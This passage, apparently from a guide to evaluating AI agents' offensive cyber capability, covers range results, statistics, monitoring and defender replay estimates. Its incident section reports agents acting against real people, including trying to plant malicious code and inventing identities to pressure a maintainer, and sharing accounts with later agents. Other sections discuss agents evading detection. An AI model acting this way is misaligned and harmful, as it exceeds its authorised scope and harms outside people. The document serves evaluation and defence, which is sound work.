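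The institute then spent five months on Zero Energy, the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. It built the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review the design. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as testing whether a model can find and exploit a route through a network in which nobody has planted one. The agent started with its own machine and no login details for the company. It received only an objective, which was to gain administrator control of the research part of the network.

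GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. An unrelated equipment fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The two Astra models succeeded in every completed run but differed in time and cost, so evaluators should record both even when every run succeeds.

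Zero Energy had automated endpoint protection, software on each machine that looks for malicious activity and can block it, but no people or AI agents responded to the intrusion. Some features made the network easier to attack than its designers wanted. AISI had to turn off one group of Windows protections because they worked badly on simulated machines, and the systems lacked the security updates released from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, which gave an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search.

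The models' unintended head start came from an error in the range's router, which let them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. In effect, they started where an intruder would be after a successful break-in, but without login details. This kind of help is legitimate in a cooperative stage if the evaluator chooses it and says so. Here it was accidental, and the result can't show whether the models would have got in from outside. Thesis9 reports that the next version will test the two starting points separately.

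Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a perfect average score on simulated network attacks but no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In AISI's tests, the model beat Zero Energy, which was also a hardened network, every time. Irregular and AISI evidently mean different things by "hardened", so a reported capability ceiling should always come with a description of the test range used to measure it.

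### How many runs

A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 runs may have a true success rate above or below 30%. The usual way to show this uncertainty is a 95% interval, and the exact (Clopper–Pearson) version is the safest choice for small numbers of runs. It excludes rates so low that they would produce a result at least this good less than 2.5% of the time, and rates so high that they would produce one at least this bad less than 2.5% of the time.

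The interval is easy to calculate when an agent succeeds in all 12 attempts. An agent with success rate p does this with probability p¹². Setting p¹² = 0.025 gives p ≈ 0.735, so the lower limit is about 74%. The upper limit is 100% because an agent that never fails would produce exactly this result.

For 3 out of 10, both ends need working out. At the lower end, the chance of three or more successes must equal 2.5%:

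1 − (1−p)¹⁰ − 10p(1−p)⁹ − 45p²(1−p)⁸ = 0.025

The lower end of the interval is p ≈ 0.067. The upper end is p ≈ 0.652, where the chance of three or fewer successes is 2.5%. The interval for Mythos Preview's true success rate on The Last Ones is therefore about 7% to 65%.

| Range and model | Successes | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
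| The Last Ones, newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

The newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded twice as often as the older one, but with ten runs each this is weak evidence of improvement. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur with probability 0.37 (Fisher's exact test). Better evidence is that the newer version completed Cooling Tower, the industrial range, and the older one did not.

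Ten runs can show that an agent is able to do something, but they are far too few to show that it is reliable. More runs narrow the interval slowly. At an observed success rate of 30%, the interval is about 12% to 54% after 20 runs and 17% to 47% after 40. An evaluator who wants to show a success rate above 90% needs 36 successes in a row. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median price, those 36 runs would cost about $6,000, which is little compared with the cost of building a range for five months.

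The evaluator should also decide in advance which runs count. AISI had good reason to set aside GPT-6 Astra's unfinished run, since the fault had nothing to do with the model. That reason doesn't apply to a run that stops because the model refused, ran out of tokens or broke its own connection, since the agent or the evaluator's limits caused it to stop. If Astra's unfinished run had counted as a failure, 11 successes out of 12 would have given an interval of 62% to 99.8% for the success rate.

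These intervals account only for chance variation between runs, not for mistakes that affect every run, such as the router error in Zero Energy. They also assume that the runs do not influence each other, which may be untrue if an agent leaves something behind for the next one.

### When a person may help

The scored runs should come first, with no human help, because they are the only ones that anyone can repeat exactly. A person can then work with the model on the tasks it failed. Ghanem calls this "task-based probing" and says AISI chose the term because "red teaming" had come to mean too many things.

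GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy would be a good candidate for testing with expert hints. The model failed every run, but AISI noted that more time, more tokens or different prompting might have changed that. If one hint from an expert is enough for the model to succeed, an attacker with some skill could provide the same help, and the developer should not rely on the failures. If the model still fails after twenty hints, the failures are much stronger evidence that it lacks the capability.

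The skill of the person giving hints affects the outcome, so the evaluator should log every hint, when it came and what the agent did next. It also helps to agree beforehand on a scale of hints, from encouraging the agent to try another direction, to naming the right machine, to naming the weakness. AgentCyberRange's levels are a written version of such a scale, so every run gets the same words. Unlike a fixed text, a person can notice when the agent is one small mistake away from success. A success with human help should be reported in its own column, because it measures what the person and the model achieve together. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker.

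### When to stop looking for a better score

Every score in the cooperative stage is a lower bound on the capability ceiling, because the evaluator can never try everything. On Zero Energy, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra would have scored 0 out of 12 if AISI had applied the two-hour limit from AgentCyberRange, since its fastest run took more than five hours. A limit of 50 million tokens, which AISI used for its harder short tasks in April, would have ended at least half the runs before they succeeded. An agent that knew about the limit might have worked differently, but probably not enough for all of them to succeed.

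In tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos Preview was still improving on The Last Ones when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. After a study with Irregular, AISI suggested that standard limits may understate how well models can perform. Thesis9 reports that AISI called even a result of 12 successes in 12 attempts "a floor, not a ceiling". According to Zorz, better software around the model, a larger budget or a person steering it could all improve the results further.

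Since the search has no natural end, the evaluator needs a rule for stopping it. One workable rule is to list the changes worth trying beforehand (a different prompt, other tools, twice the budget) and stop when several in a row, including the larger budget, raise the score by less than a stated amount. The index of AI Security Institute (AISI) posts lists a protocol for elicitation experiments. AISI's open-source tool optstop handles the related problem of when to stop repeating runs. It keeps running an evaluation where the uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough. This doesn't settle when to stop improving the set-up, because a poor set-up can give a very stable score.

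Chance can also make a set-up look better than it is. Suppose an evaluator tries ten equally good set-ups, each with a true success rate of 30%, and runs each one ten times. The best of them will show five or more successes about 80% of the time, and reporting that score would overstate its true success rate. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing the set-up on practice tasks and then running it afresh on the range used for the reported result. The number of steps completed is a better basis for the choice than the number of full successes. On The Last Ones, for example, a change that raises the average from 16 steps to 22 is much easier to detect than one extra success in ten runs.

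The final statement should include the stopping point, because "the agent failed" is hard to use on its own. A reader can judge a statement such as "the agent failed in 20 runs of 200 million tokens each, with a full list of weaknesses, after four changes to the set-up, the last two of which made no difference". If the money ran out while the scores were still rising, the evaluator should say so and not present the result as evidence that the agent lacks the ability.

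### What full assistance cost in July 2026

A human penetration tester knows where the authorised target ends, but an AI agent with its filters off and a large budget may go beyond it, as several did in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine comparison of an existing range with a new one, using seven models over 122 runs. The institute had switched off the developers' filters and given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would.

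On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems. AISI found that agents had taken 19 actions against real people and organisations, across 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several identities to press a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert, and its investigation found no evidence of real-world harm.

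The average was one run in twelve, but the rate differed greatly between models. Two of the actions came from one of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and must have occurred in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. The agents used the internet access that the evaluators had given them, and none broke out of the isolated test environment.

AISI concluded that the agents did these things to complete the task. Several mistakes made this more likely. In some runs the prompt wrongly implied that the task couldn't be solved within its intended scope, though agents also overstepped in others where the instructions were correct. Nobody had told the agents to use the internet only for tools, or to leave real people alone. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, so the security team found the problem through general monitoring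 of the institute's systems.

This matters for the cooperative stage, which is meant to remove obstacles from a persistent agent and give it hard targets. The incident also made the measurements less reliable. One agent left public messages offering to work together and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Those runs were no longer independent, so an interval calculated from them would be too narrow.

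AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that the institute had made the three changes it had promised: tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring of evaluations, and a review of how it designs tests and their environments. Most evaluation work could then resume. The team now has to justify internet access each time, and it checks that the intended route can solve the task.

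Other evaluators should put these measures in place before switching off any safeguard. The measures are still necessary for newer models, since AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. But a monitor that stops the agent too readily inside the range acts as a defender and lowers the score that the cooperative stage is meant to maximise. The monitor should therefore block actions aimed outside the range, avoid interfering inside the simulated network, and log every intervention.

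### Working without the internet

Cutting off the internet should, in principle, lower the measured ceiling. A real attacker can download tools, read manuals and look up weaknesses that became public after the model's training ended. An agent without these resources is not getting the full help this stage is supposed to provide.

The results from Zero Energy are mildly reassuring about testing offline. AISI kept the internet off throughout, and the two Astra models still succeeded in all 23 runs that finished, building or repairing tools where needed. Models this strong clearly didn't need a connection on this range. A connection could still have saved time and money, but that wouldn't appear in the success count, which was already at its maximum. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret because AISI ran no online version for comparison. The model may have lacked the ability, or only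 some software that it could have downloaded in a minute.

Internet access can also raise an agent's score for reasons other than hacking skill. The agent might find a published solution to the range, or use an account that an earlier agent left behind, as happened in July. Part of any drop in score after disconnection may come from losing such shortcuts, and that part is desirable.

A local library would replace most of what a legitimate attacker gets from the internet. It could hold copies of common software, manuals and databases of known weaknesses, all up to date on the day of the test. The evaluator should log every request the agent makes for something the library lacks. If the agent asks for a tool that any attacker could download, a person can check the tool, add it to the library and run the test again. If the agent asks to get help from a stranger on a public website, the evaluator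 would send that request to the security team.

The evaluator would still need to measure how much disconnection hurts the model's performance. The same model could attack the same range ten times with only the library and ten times with the library and tightly filtered internet access, and the evaluator could compare successes, steps completed and hours taken. The comparison is most valuable for a model that fails offline, because its developer may want to present the failure as evidence of inability, even though real attackers would be online.

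## Recording what defenders would have seen

During the cooperative stage, the evaluator can also measure how visible the agent is by leaving the monitoring tools on and asking analysts to read the alerts without acting on them.

The Defense Department's cooperative assessment uses detect-only monitoring, in which defenders log what they detect and how they would respond, but don't carry out the response. If a defender disconnected the testers on the first morning, the testers would never reach weaknesses deeper in the system, and its owners would enter the adversarial assessment unaware of them.

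For an AI agent, the log also helps the evaluator predict how the adversarial stage will go. If an agent succeeds in every run but analysts would have cut it off within ten minutes each time, defenders would probably stop it, and the evaluator learns this before paying for live defenders. The two-stage sequence never tests a fully informed agent against defenders. However, the agent is fully informed in the first stage, so the evaluator can use the alerts from those runs to estimate how many of them defenders would have stopped in time.

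### Product tests with blocking off, then on

MITRE, an American not-for-profit research organisation, tests security products in a similar order. It imitates the attacks of a known hacking group on a network the product protects. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes two tests. In the detection test, the attack runs to the end without intervention, and MITRE records what the product detected at each step. In the protection test, the defenders can intervene, and MITRE records where they blocked the attack. According to Cynet, which sells one of the products, detection takes the first three days, including a second try after changes to the product's settings, and protection takes the fourth. ESET, another vendor, says the 2025 round kept the two tests separate.

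MITRE tests defenders against scripted attacks, so its detection results don't depend on how an attacker reacts. Its two tests are also hard to compare step by step, since the 2024 round used a different attack plan for each, according to Forrester's *Don’t Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*.

A security product's detection and protection scores can differ widely. In 2025, ESET reported 66.67% for detection and 100% for protection for the same product. A defender who misses a third of the steps can still stop an attack by catching an early one. So when evaluators study the alerts an AI agent triggers, the time of the first useful alert matters more than the share of steps defenders noticed.

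### What AI agents have left in the logs

Evaluators have published few records of how visible AI agents are to defenders. One comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), which spent two weeks using several models to look for configuration mistakes in a separate copy of its own research platform. In AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, the attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach data that a researcher should not see. One model found a five-step route to other users' data for less than £150 in tokens.

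The copy had the same detection systems as the live platform. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system, with sensors on the machines as well as scans of the cloud environment, flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials and unexpected traffic. An evaluator with only the basic system would have concluded that defenders could not have detected the agent. AISI gives no times for the alerts, so readers can't tell whether a defender who responded promptly would have stopped the agent before it reached the data.

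In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten human professionals and several AI agents look for vulnerabilities in a real university computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Their agent, ARTEMIS, found nine valid vulnerabilities and came second overall. A member of the IT department watched the network's logs while the agents ran. The IT team could have intervened, but they knew about the test and manually approved flagged actions that they would normally have blocked.

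ARTEMIS's score is therefore a cooperative result, even though the network was real and in daily use. Lin and colleagues list the lack of authentic defensive conditions among the study's limitations. Each approval let an intruder continue, so a timestamped list of approvals would have served as a detect-only record. The researchers plan to add defensive tools to their logging.

*AgentCyberRange* suggests that agents are often noisy when noise carries no penalty, since they kept setting off its fake services. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) found that its attack agents also left traces that common security tools look for, and it proposes measuring which traces would produce high-confidence alerts. *StealthBench* (2026) uses a panel of judges to rate agents on six aspects of stealth, because experts may reasonably disagree about whether a given pattern of scanning is noisy. An alert log removes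 part of that disagreement because it records whether a particular product with particular settings raised an alert.

### Setting up the monitoring

Because the choice of sensors affects the answer so much, the evaluator should run at least one basic system and one strong one side by side. The AI defender in *BlueSTAR* (2026) uses Windows security logs, Sysmon (a Microsoft tool that records activity on each machine) and Suricata (which inspects network traffic). These would be a reasonable minimum for an office network. The evaluator should also keep the raw logs so that newer detection rules can be applied to the same runs later.

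All of these tools must record without blocking. MITRE asked for this in a 2022 test of companies that monitor customers' networks, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Unit 42 Strikes Oil in MITRE Engenuity Managed Services Evaluation*. Security products often block by default, so the evaluator should first set off a harmless alarm on the range and check that the tools raise an alert and do nothing else.

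Every machine needs to use the same clock, and the evaluator needs four kinds of entry:

| Entry | What to record |
|---|---|
| Agent action | Start and end time, target machine, whether it worked, which sub-agent took it |
| Milestone | Time at which the agent gained each machine or account, and reached the goal |
| Alert | Time of the suspicious activity, time the alert reached an analyst, which sensor raised it |
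| Queued response | Time of the decision, who made it, the action chosen, the machine or account it would affect |

Each alert needs two timestamps because some alerts arrive late. MITRE labels a detection "delayed" if the alert appears well after the step that caused it. Each agent action needs a sub-agent label because sub-agents may act at the same time. ARTEMIS had up to eight working in parallel, and without labels it would be hard to match an alert to the action that caused it.

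The analysts then choose from a fixed menu of responses. *BlueSTAR*'s defender can end a login session, isolate a machine, stop a program, delete a user account or revoke a certificate. In detect-only monitoring, the system logs each choice without carrying it out. The menu should also include "ignore", "investigate further" and "ask a manager". An AI analyst should have no permission to change the network, since an instruction not to act is a weaker safeguard.

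Analysts should see the alerts and logs as they arrive, without the agent's transcript or the list of planted weaknesses. Ideally, they should not know when an attack will begin. In its 2022 test, MITRE withheld the attackers' identity, timing and methods until the end. Analysts should also be able to look back over the whole run, because one alert may not be enough to act on. Irregular makes this point about a state-backed campaign that Anthropic reported, in which an AI system did most of the work. Each action resembled a busy engineer's ordinary work, and the intrusion became apparent only from the sequence of actions.

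An analyst's first queued response is the most informative, because after it the analyst is watching an intruder who should already have lost a machine or an account, and later decisions become less realistic. Since no response altered the attack, the evaluator can replay the same alerts, at their original speed, to a different analyst or a newer AI defender. With recordings of ten runs, the evaluator could test a hospital's part-time administrator and a bank's security team without any further attacks. These later analysts can study only what the sensors saved, whereas a live defender could inspect the machine itself.

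### The replay estimate

A replay estimate is a calculation of how far an attack would have got if defenders had responded, based on detect-only records. Red Canary, a company that monitors customers' networks, produced the data needed for one in MITRE's 2022 test. Donohue explains in *Crude OilRig* that the company had switched off blocking and set its response tool to report what it would have done.

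An imaginary employee downloaded a malicious document at 12:10 on 13 July. At 12:48 the tool began sending notices that would normally have come with an order to isolate the machine. The attackers' password-stealing program did not reach that machine until 18:03, so defenders would have had five and a quarter hours to isolate it before the theft. Donohue judges that the normal response would probably have crippled the attack or ended it. This is a vendor's view of its own product. MITRE's attackers also left hours between steps, which an AI agent has no reason to do. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took over its whole target in about five and a quarter hours.

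The simplest replay estimate considers only the final goal. For each successful run, let A be the time of the first alert, G the time the agent reached its goal, and d the response delay, from the alert until a response takes effect. The success survives if A + d ≥ G or if there was no alert. The estimate for a given delay is the share of successes that survive.

Here are ten successful runs with invented numbers, in hours and minutes from the start of each run:

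| Run (invented numbers) | First alert | Goal reached | Time left for defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:20 | 5:40 | 5:20 |
| 2 | 1:10 | 6:00 | 4:50 |
| 3 | 0:45 | 3:15 | 2:30 |
| 4 | 2:30 | 4:10 | 1:40 |
| 5 | 3:50 | 7:20 | 3:30 |
| 6 | 4:05 | 4:45 | 0:40 |
| 7 | 1:30 | 9:00 | 7:30 |
| 8 | 5:10 | 5:20 | 0:10 |
| 9 | none | 6:30 | none |
| 10 | 0:15 | 8:25 | 8:10 |

With a one-hour delay, the agent still succeeds in runs 6, 8 and 9. The same count for other delays gives:

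| Response delay | Successes that survive (invented numbers) |
|---|---|
| None (instant automatic response) | 1 of 10 |
| 15 minutes | 2 of 10 |
| 1 hour | 3 of 10 |
| 2 hours | 4 of 10 |
| 4 hours | 6 of 10 |
| 8 hours | 9 of 10 |

If these ten successes came from 20 runs, the estimated success rate against defenders with a one-hour delay is 3 in 20, or 15%. The evaluator should publish the whole table because nobody knows in advance how fast a victim would react. During the July incident, staff at the AI Security Institute began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert and stopped every run within an hour, but it was a weekday morning and the responsible team was at work. If half of all attacks met a one-hour response and half a four-hour response, the estimate would be the average of 30% and 60%, or 45%.

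Different alerts may also need different delays. *BlueSTAR* has detectors that trigger a response after a single unambiguous event, and a language model that analyzes the less obvious evidence afterwards. An evaluator could assign a delay of a few seconds to alerts from the detectors and an hour to anything that needs a manager's approval.

The agent's speed matters as much as the defenders'. If a newer model took the same steps twice as fast, defenders would have half as much time in every run. Four successes instead of three would survive a one-hour delay, and nine instead of six would survive a four-hour delay. An agent's speed depends partly on how busy the developer's servers are, so the evaluator should record the time the agent spends waiting for the model. Otherwise slow responses will make the agent look easier to catch.

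### Where the estimate goes wrong

Evaluators can check the replay estimate against real outcomes in the adversarial stage, but several errors in the estimate are predictable. Most make the agent look easier to stop than it is.

In the cooperative stage, the agent usually has no reason to avoid notice. A real attacker would tell it to, and a capable agent might then trigger its first alert much later or not at all. The evaluator can repeat some runs with a warning that defenders are watching and a penalty for triggering alerts, and produce a separate estimate from those runs. The evaluator can also compare success rates between the two sets of runs to see whether, and by how much, caution makes the agent less successful.

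The estimate also assumes the first response ends the attack. An agent that loses access to one machine may still control others, and it may change its plan once it notices the loss. A stricter calculation counts a run as stopped only if the queued responses would have cut off every machine and account the agent controlled at that moment. Reporting both versions gives a range, though neither accounts for an agent that breaks in again from the beginning.

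Some errors instead make the attacker look too successful. A response that fails to remove the agent could still slow it down until its budget runs out. An agent with a full list of weaknesses also has less searching to do, so it probably makes less noise and finishes sooner than one working without help. The estimate from helped runs therefore applies best to a well-informed attacker and may overstate what an uninformed one could do.

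An alert is also much less than a correct response. Shen and colleagues examined the security company CrowdStrike's claim to have detected all 20 steps of an attack in one of MITRE's evaluations. Those steps contained 174 smaller ones. The product recorded 152 of them but raised alarms for only 64 of the 174 (37%). Analysts have little reason to act on log entries that never become alarms.

Analysts may dismiss alarms. Suppose that in runs 1, 7 and 10 of the invented example, the analysts ignored the early alerts and queued a useful response only after a later one, 30 or 40 minutes before the agent reached its goal. With a one-hour delay, the agent would then succeed in six runs instead of three. The evaluator should count the delay from the first alert that led to a correct queued response, and somebody who knows the agent's actual route should judge which responses were correct.

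False alarms are the hardest problem to see on a range. A defender who isolated a machine after every alert would get an excellent replay estimate but make the network unusable. To guard against this, MITRE's 2024 round added harmless background activity and counted each product's alerts. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports that one protection test in the 2025 round consisted entirely of harmless activity, and that three vendors blocked some of it. MITRE dropped another test because legitimate administration was too difficult to distinguish from an attack.

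In a range without simulated users, almost every alert comes from the agent, so the analysts appear faster and more accurate than they would be at work. The evaluator should add ordinary user activity, run the range for some time with no attack, and report how many responses the analysts queued against innocent users.

Ordinary activity also lengthens the response delay. Suppose a network produces 200 alerts a day and each takes five minutes to check (both numbers are invented). One analyst can check 96 in an eight-hour shift, so more than half would wait for another analyst or the next day. If the agent's alert is among those, an eight-hour delay is more realistic than a one-hour delay, and nine of the ten successes in the example would still count as successes.

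## Moving from the first stage to the second

By the end of the cooperative stage, the evaluator has transcripts of every run, a log of alerts and usually a list of faults in the range. Some of this would help the agent or the defenders in the adversarial stage, so the evaluator has to decide beforehand who gets which findings. The evaluator also has to decide whether to change the network before that stage starts. The Defense Department has rules for this hand-over, but its programmes haven't always followed them.

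### The hand-over between the department's two assessments

In the department's sequence, the attackers get the findings, and testers at OPTEVFOR use them to write storyboards, which are planned attacks from three starting points: an insider with an account, a "nearsider" who can physically reach the equipment but has no account, and an outsider with neither an account nor physical access.

Some programme officials think this makes the test unrealistic, because testers have more information and access than an enemy would. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, recorded this objection from officials of one programme in its October 2018 report, *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*. Test organisations and the National Security Agency rejected it, because enemies don't share the testers' limits on time and money. One team had only 41 hours with a system,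 whereas a determined enemy could spend months or years on it.

In 2018, DOT&E asked for a gap between the assessments where possible, long enough for repairs but short enough that the findings still help to plan the attack. The office did not specify a number of days, and the right number is hard to choose for a weapon. Officials from one programme told GAO that they were supposed to install security updates within 21 days of release, but that fully testing an update could take months.

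After repairs, the attackers may face a different system from the one the cooperative team examined. DOT&E asks planners to describe the system's architecture for each stage's events, including any differences from the production version. The Navy has a separate procedure for checking repairs. The programme lists in writing the flaws it has corrected, and the testers plan how to check each one and whether to look for new problems elsewhere. Passing this check doesn't change a verdict of "Not Cyber Survivable", because it covers only the listed flaws.

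OPTEVFOR prefers to run both assessments on the same ship or installation. When the cooperative assessment took place in a laboratory, the adversarial assessment has historically taken longer, because the testers first had to confirm their laboratory findings on the real system.

### How often the repairs happen

GAO reviewed cyber tests from 2012 to 2017 and found that programmes had left known flaws unfixed. One programme had corrected only 1 of the 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment, and the next test team used the same vulnerabilities to take control of the system. Officials said they had identified a solution but that for some reason nobody had put it in place, and they blamed a contractor. In another test, the team exploited 10 vulnerabilities that earlier assessments had identified.

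The hand-over has also worked well. DOT&E's *Cybersecurity*, a chapter of its annual report for 2018, describes an assessment that found several vulnerabilities in a major military command. The command's leaders reported the problem to their superiors and made repairs a top priority. Within 60 days the command had fixed every vulnerability, and the assessment team had checked the fixes. DOT&E calls this cycle "Find-Fix-Verify".

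These are single cases, so they don't give a repair rate. GAO's examples also come from earlier assessments in general, which may not have been cooperative as defined here. Still, the difference between 1 of 20 and all of them suggests that scheduling time for repairs does little unless someone senior wants them made and someone independent checks them.

The gap between the two stages is harder to use when testers find vulnerabilities late. Defense Daily's *DOT&E Finds More Than 400 Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* covers DOT&E's report for 2013, the year before the two-stage test began. Testers found the vulnerabilities in 33 systems and could have found about 90% of them during development, when there was more time for fixes.

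### Should the network change?

A repair window for the network makes little sense in a test of an AI agent, because the evaluator wants to learn about the agent. If the evaluator closes the weaknesses the agent used in the cooperative stage, the agent will succeed less often in the adversarial stage for reasons unrelated to the defenders. Closing all of them could leave the agent no way through.

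The evaluator does need time to repair the test itself. The cooperative runs may expose a mistake in the range, such as the router error in Zero Energy, or a broken tool in the agent's software. Once these are fixed, the earlier results come from a different test, so the evaluator should repeat some cooperative runs, as the Navy's testers do when they check repairs.

Once the range works, the simplest choice is to use the same network in both stages, so that a change in the network can't explain any drop in success. The risk is that the people who tuned the agent know which approach worked in the first stage, and the defenders may know where the agent went.

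A sealed variant avoids this. Another team builds a network with the same size and kinds of weakness as the original, but with different machine names, passwords and routes. Nobody who tuned the agent or will defend the network sees it before the adversarial stage. It is difficult to make the variant as hard as the original, and the evaluator can't judge that by looking at it.

Suppose the agent succeeds in 9 of 10 undefended runs on the original network, 6 of 10 undefended runs on the variant, and 2 of 10 defended runs on the variant. The evaluator should compare the defended runs with the undefended runs on the variant. That comparison suggests that the defenders prevented about four successes, whereas a comparison with the original network would suggest seven. The evaluator should not claim that the variant is harder, because the gap between 9 and 6 could easily be chance.

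### Does the agent keep its notes?

The department's attackers start with the findings from the cooperative stage, so there is a case for letting an AI agent do the same. Doing so saves hours of searching while expensive defenders wait, and it represents an enemy who has studied the target. DOT&E has also seen one team of attackers use another's findings. In a 2018 assessment, a red team's access to one command allowed a separate red team, playing the same enemy, to attack a different command.

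If an agent's notes from the first stage include the passwords and the whole route, a second-stage run on the same network tests only whether the agent can follow its own instructions while defenders are watching. That is a fair worst case, but it provides little evidence of whether an agent could find the route under pressure. If the network has changed, old notes can make the agent look weaker than one with no notes, because it may waste hours on a closed route and set off alarms there.

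The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) has a useful rule for what to tell attackers in a test. A hired team attacks a bank's live systems, and the bank may give the team extra information, but it should be information that an advanced attacker could have obtained with more time and without moral or legal limits. A network diagram usually meets this standard, while a list of weaknesses that the evaluator planted last week is harder to justify.

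Writing one dossier for all runs is better than letting the agent carry over its own notes. If ten runs all start from the notes of one lucky run, they share that run's discoveries and are no longer independent. The evaluator can also give a fixed dossier to a random half of the runs and measure how much it helps.

Information from earlier runs can also reach the agent by accident. The agent's software may save a memory file between sessions, or an earlier run may have left files or accounts on the range, as agents did on the public internet in July. The evaluator should start each run from a clean copy of both the range and the agent's software. To check for leaks, the evaluator can change a few passwords between the stages. If a supposedly fresh agent tries an old password that it had no way to learn during the run, information has leaked from an earlier run.

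### Do the defenders learn the agent's habits?

Real defenders practise, and according to DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments* (2020), commands that train routinely under cyber attack can better sustain their critical missions. If an evaluator bans all preparation, the defenders in the test may be weaker than those a real intruder would meet.

Analysts who took part in detect-only monitoring know what the agent's first alert looks like and which machine it attacks next. Real defenders won't have watched the agent break into the same network a week earlier. If the same analysts defend the network in the second stage, they may cut the agent off in minutes, and the developer may then cite the result as evidence that ordinary defenders would stop it. This makes the agent look safer than it is, and readers can't detect the error from the published success rate.

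The evaluator should use different people for the two stages. The live defenders can have a general briefing on how AI agents behave, based on attacks on other networks, because a competent security team could get one. Engineers should not adjust the detection software's rules to fit the first stage's alerts, since this would give the defenders the benefit of having seen that stage. An AI defender should start without access to the first stage's logs.

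Running a cooperative stage first can also make defenders suspect a test. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) lists such suspicion as one reason to interrupt a covert test, because defenders may stray from their normal procedures. They might act more boldly than in a real incident, or escalate less because they assume nobody is in danger.

### Is the model frozen?

The evaluator should keep the model, its software, prompt, computing budget and safeguards the same in both stages, except for changes the test is meant to measure. Developers often update their models, and using a better version in the second stage can hide part of the defenders' effect. If the developer switches safeguards back on between the stages, the evaluator may mistake refusals for good defence.

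If the evaluator freezes the model version and the gap between stages is long, the second stage will test a model that attackers have already replaced, which is the staleness DOT&E wanted to avoid. The evaluator can shorten the gap or test the new version separately. It would be reasonable to freeze one version for the comparison, then repeat about ten cooperative runs with the new version. If the new version does much better than the frozen one, the defended runs need repeating too.

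The evaluator should also record the exact version of everything, including the model, on the day each stage begins, because a company may change the system behind a product name without announcing it.

### Granting access with a white card

If an agent can't get into the network, the evaluator can't see what it would do inside, and live defenders may already have spent a whole day on the test. With a white card, the evaluator simulates the break-in by giving the agent access, perhaps an ordinary employee's login, and lets the attack continue.

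DOT&E lists white cards as one remedy for limits on a test, such as a safety rule against altering live data. TIBER testers use an equivalent, called a leg-up, when they run out of time or the bank keeps them out. The ECB rules out leg-ups that hand over the final target or switch off security controls, since they would remove what the test should measure.

The evaluator should set the rules for leg-ups before the run, because a person deciding during it could let sympathy for a struggling agent or impatience with a slow one affect the results. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025), the test plan covers when and how testers get leg-ups if they miss a milestone. The *TIBER-NO Leg-Up Guidance* (2023), from Norway's central bank, includes criteria for activating leg-ups and a system of codes. An AI agent could, for example, get one login after six hours without entry,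 on a machine it has not already attacked. The machine should be new to the agent because, according to the ECB, reusing a path that defenders have already detected is a common mistake.

White cards can also help the defenders. GAO reports that when operators failed to notice an attack, the test team told them about it to measure their response. In some cases, the operators still couldn't respond effectively, so their problems went beyond detection. An evaluator can likewise warn the defenders at a set time, then record that they missed the attack and how long they took to deal with it after the warning.

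Near the end of a test, when defenders keep catching the attackers, the ECB's guidance also allows "catch-and-release". The defenders report each detection over a dedicated channel, the testers confirm that it belongs to the test, and the defenders then release the isolated machine or account. An evaluator could use this to collect several detection times from one run. But the defenders know by then that they are in a test, so the later times are probably shorter than they would be in a real attack.

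The main danger lies in the reporting. Here are ten defended runs with invented numbers:

| Outcome (invented numbers) | Runs |
|---|---|
| Agent got in unaided | 3 of 10 |
| Agent got in unaided and reached its goal | 1 of 10 |
| Defences kept the agent out, so it got a white card | 7 of 10 |
| Agent reached its goal after a white card | 4 of 7 |

The agent broke in and reached its goal once in ten runs, and that is the success rate to report. Adding the four successful white-card runs would give five out of ten, but would ignore seven successful defences. The 4 of 7 belongs on its own line, labelled as the result for an attacker who already has a login, which is useful to know because attackers can buy or steal logins. Both figures are rough, with exact 95% intervals of about 0.3% to 45% for 1 of 10 and 18% to 90% for 4 of 7.

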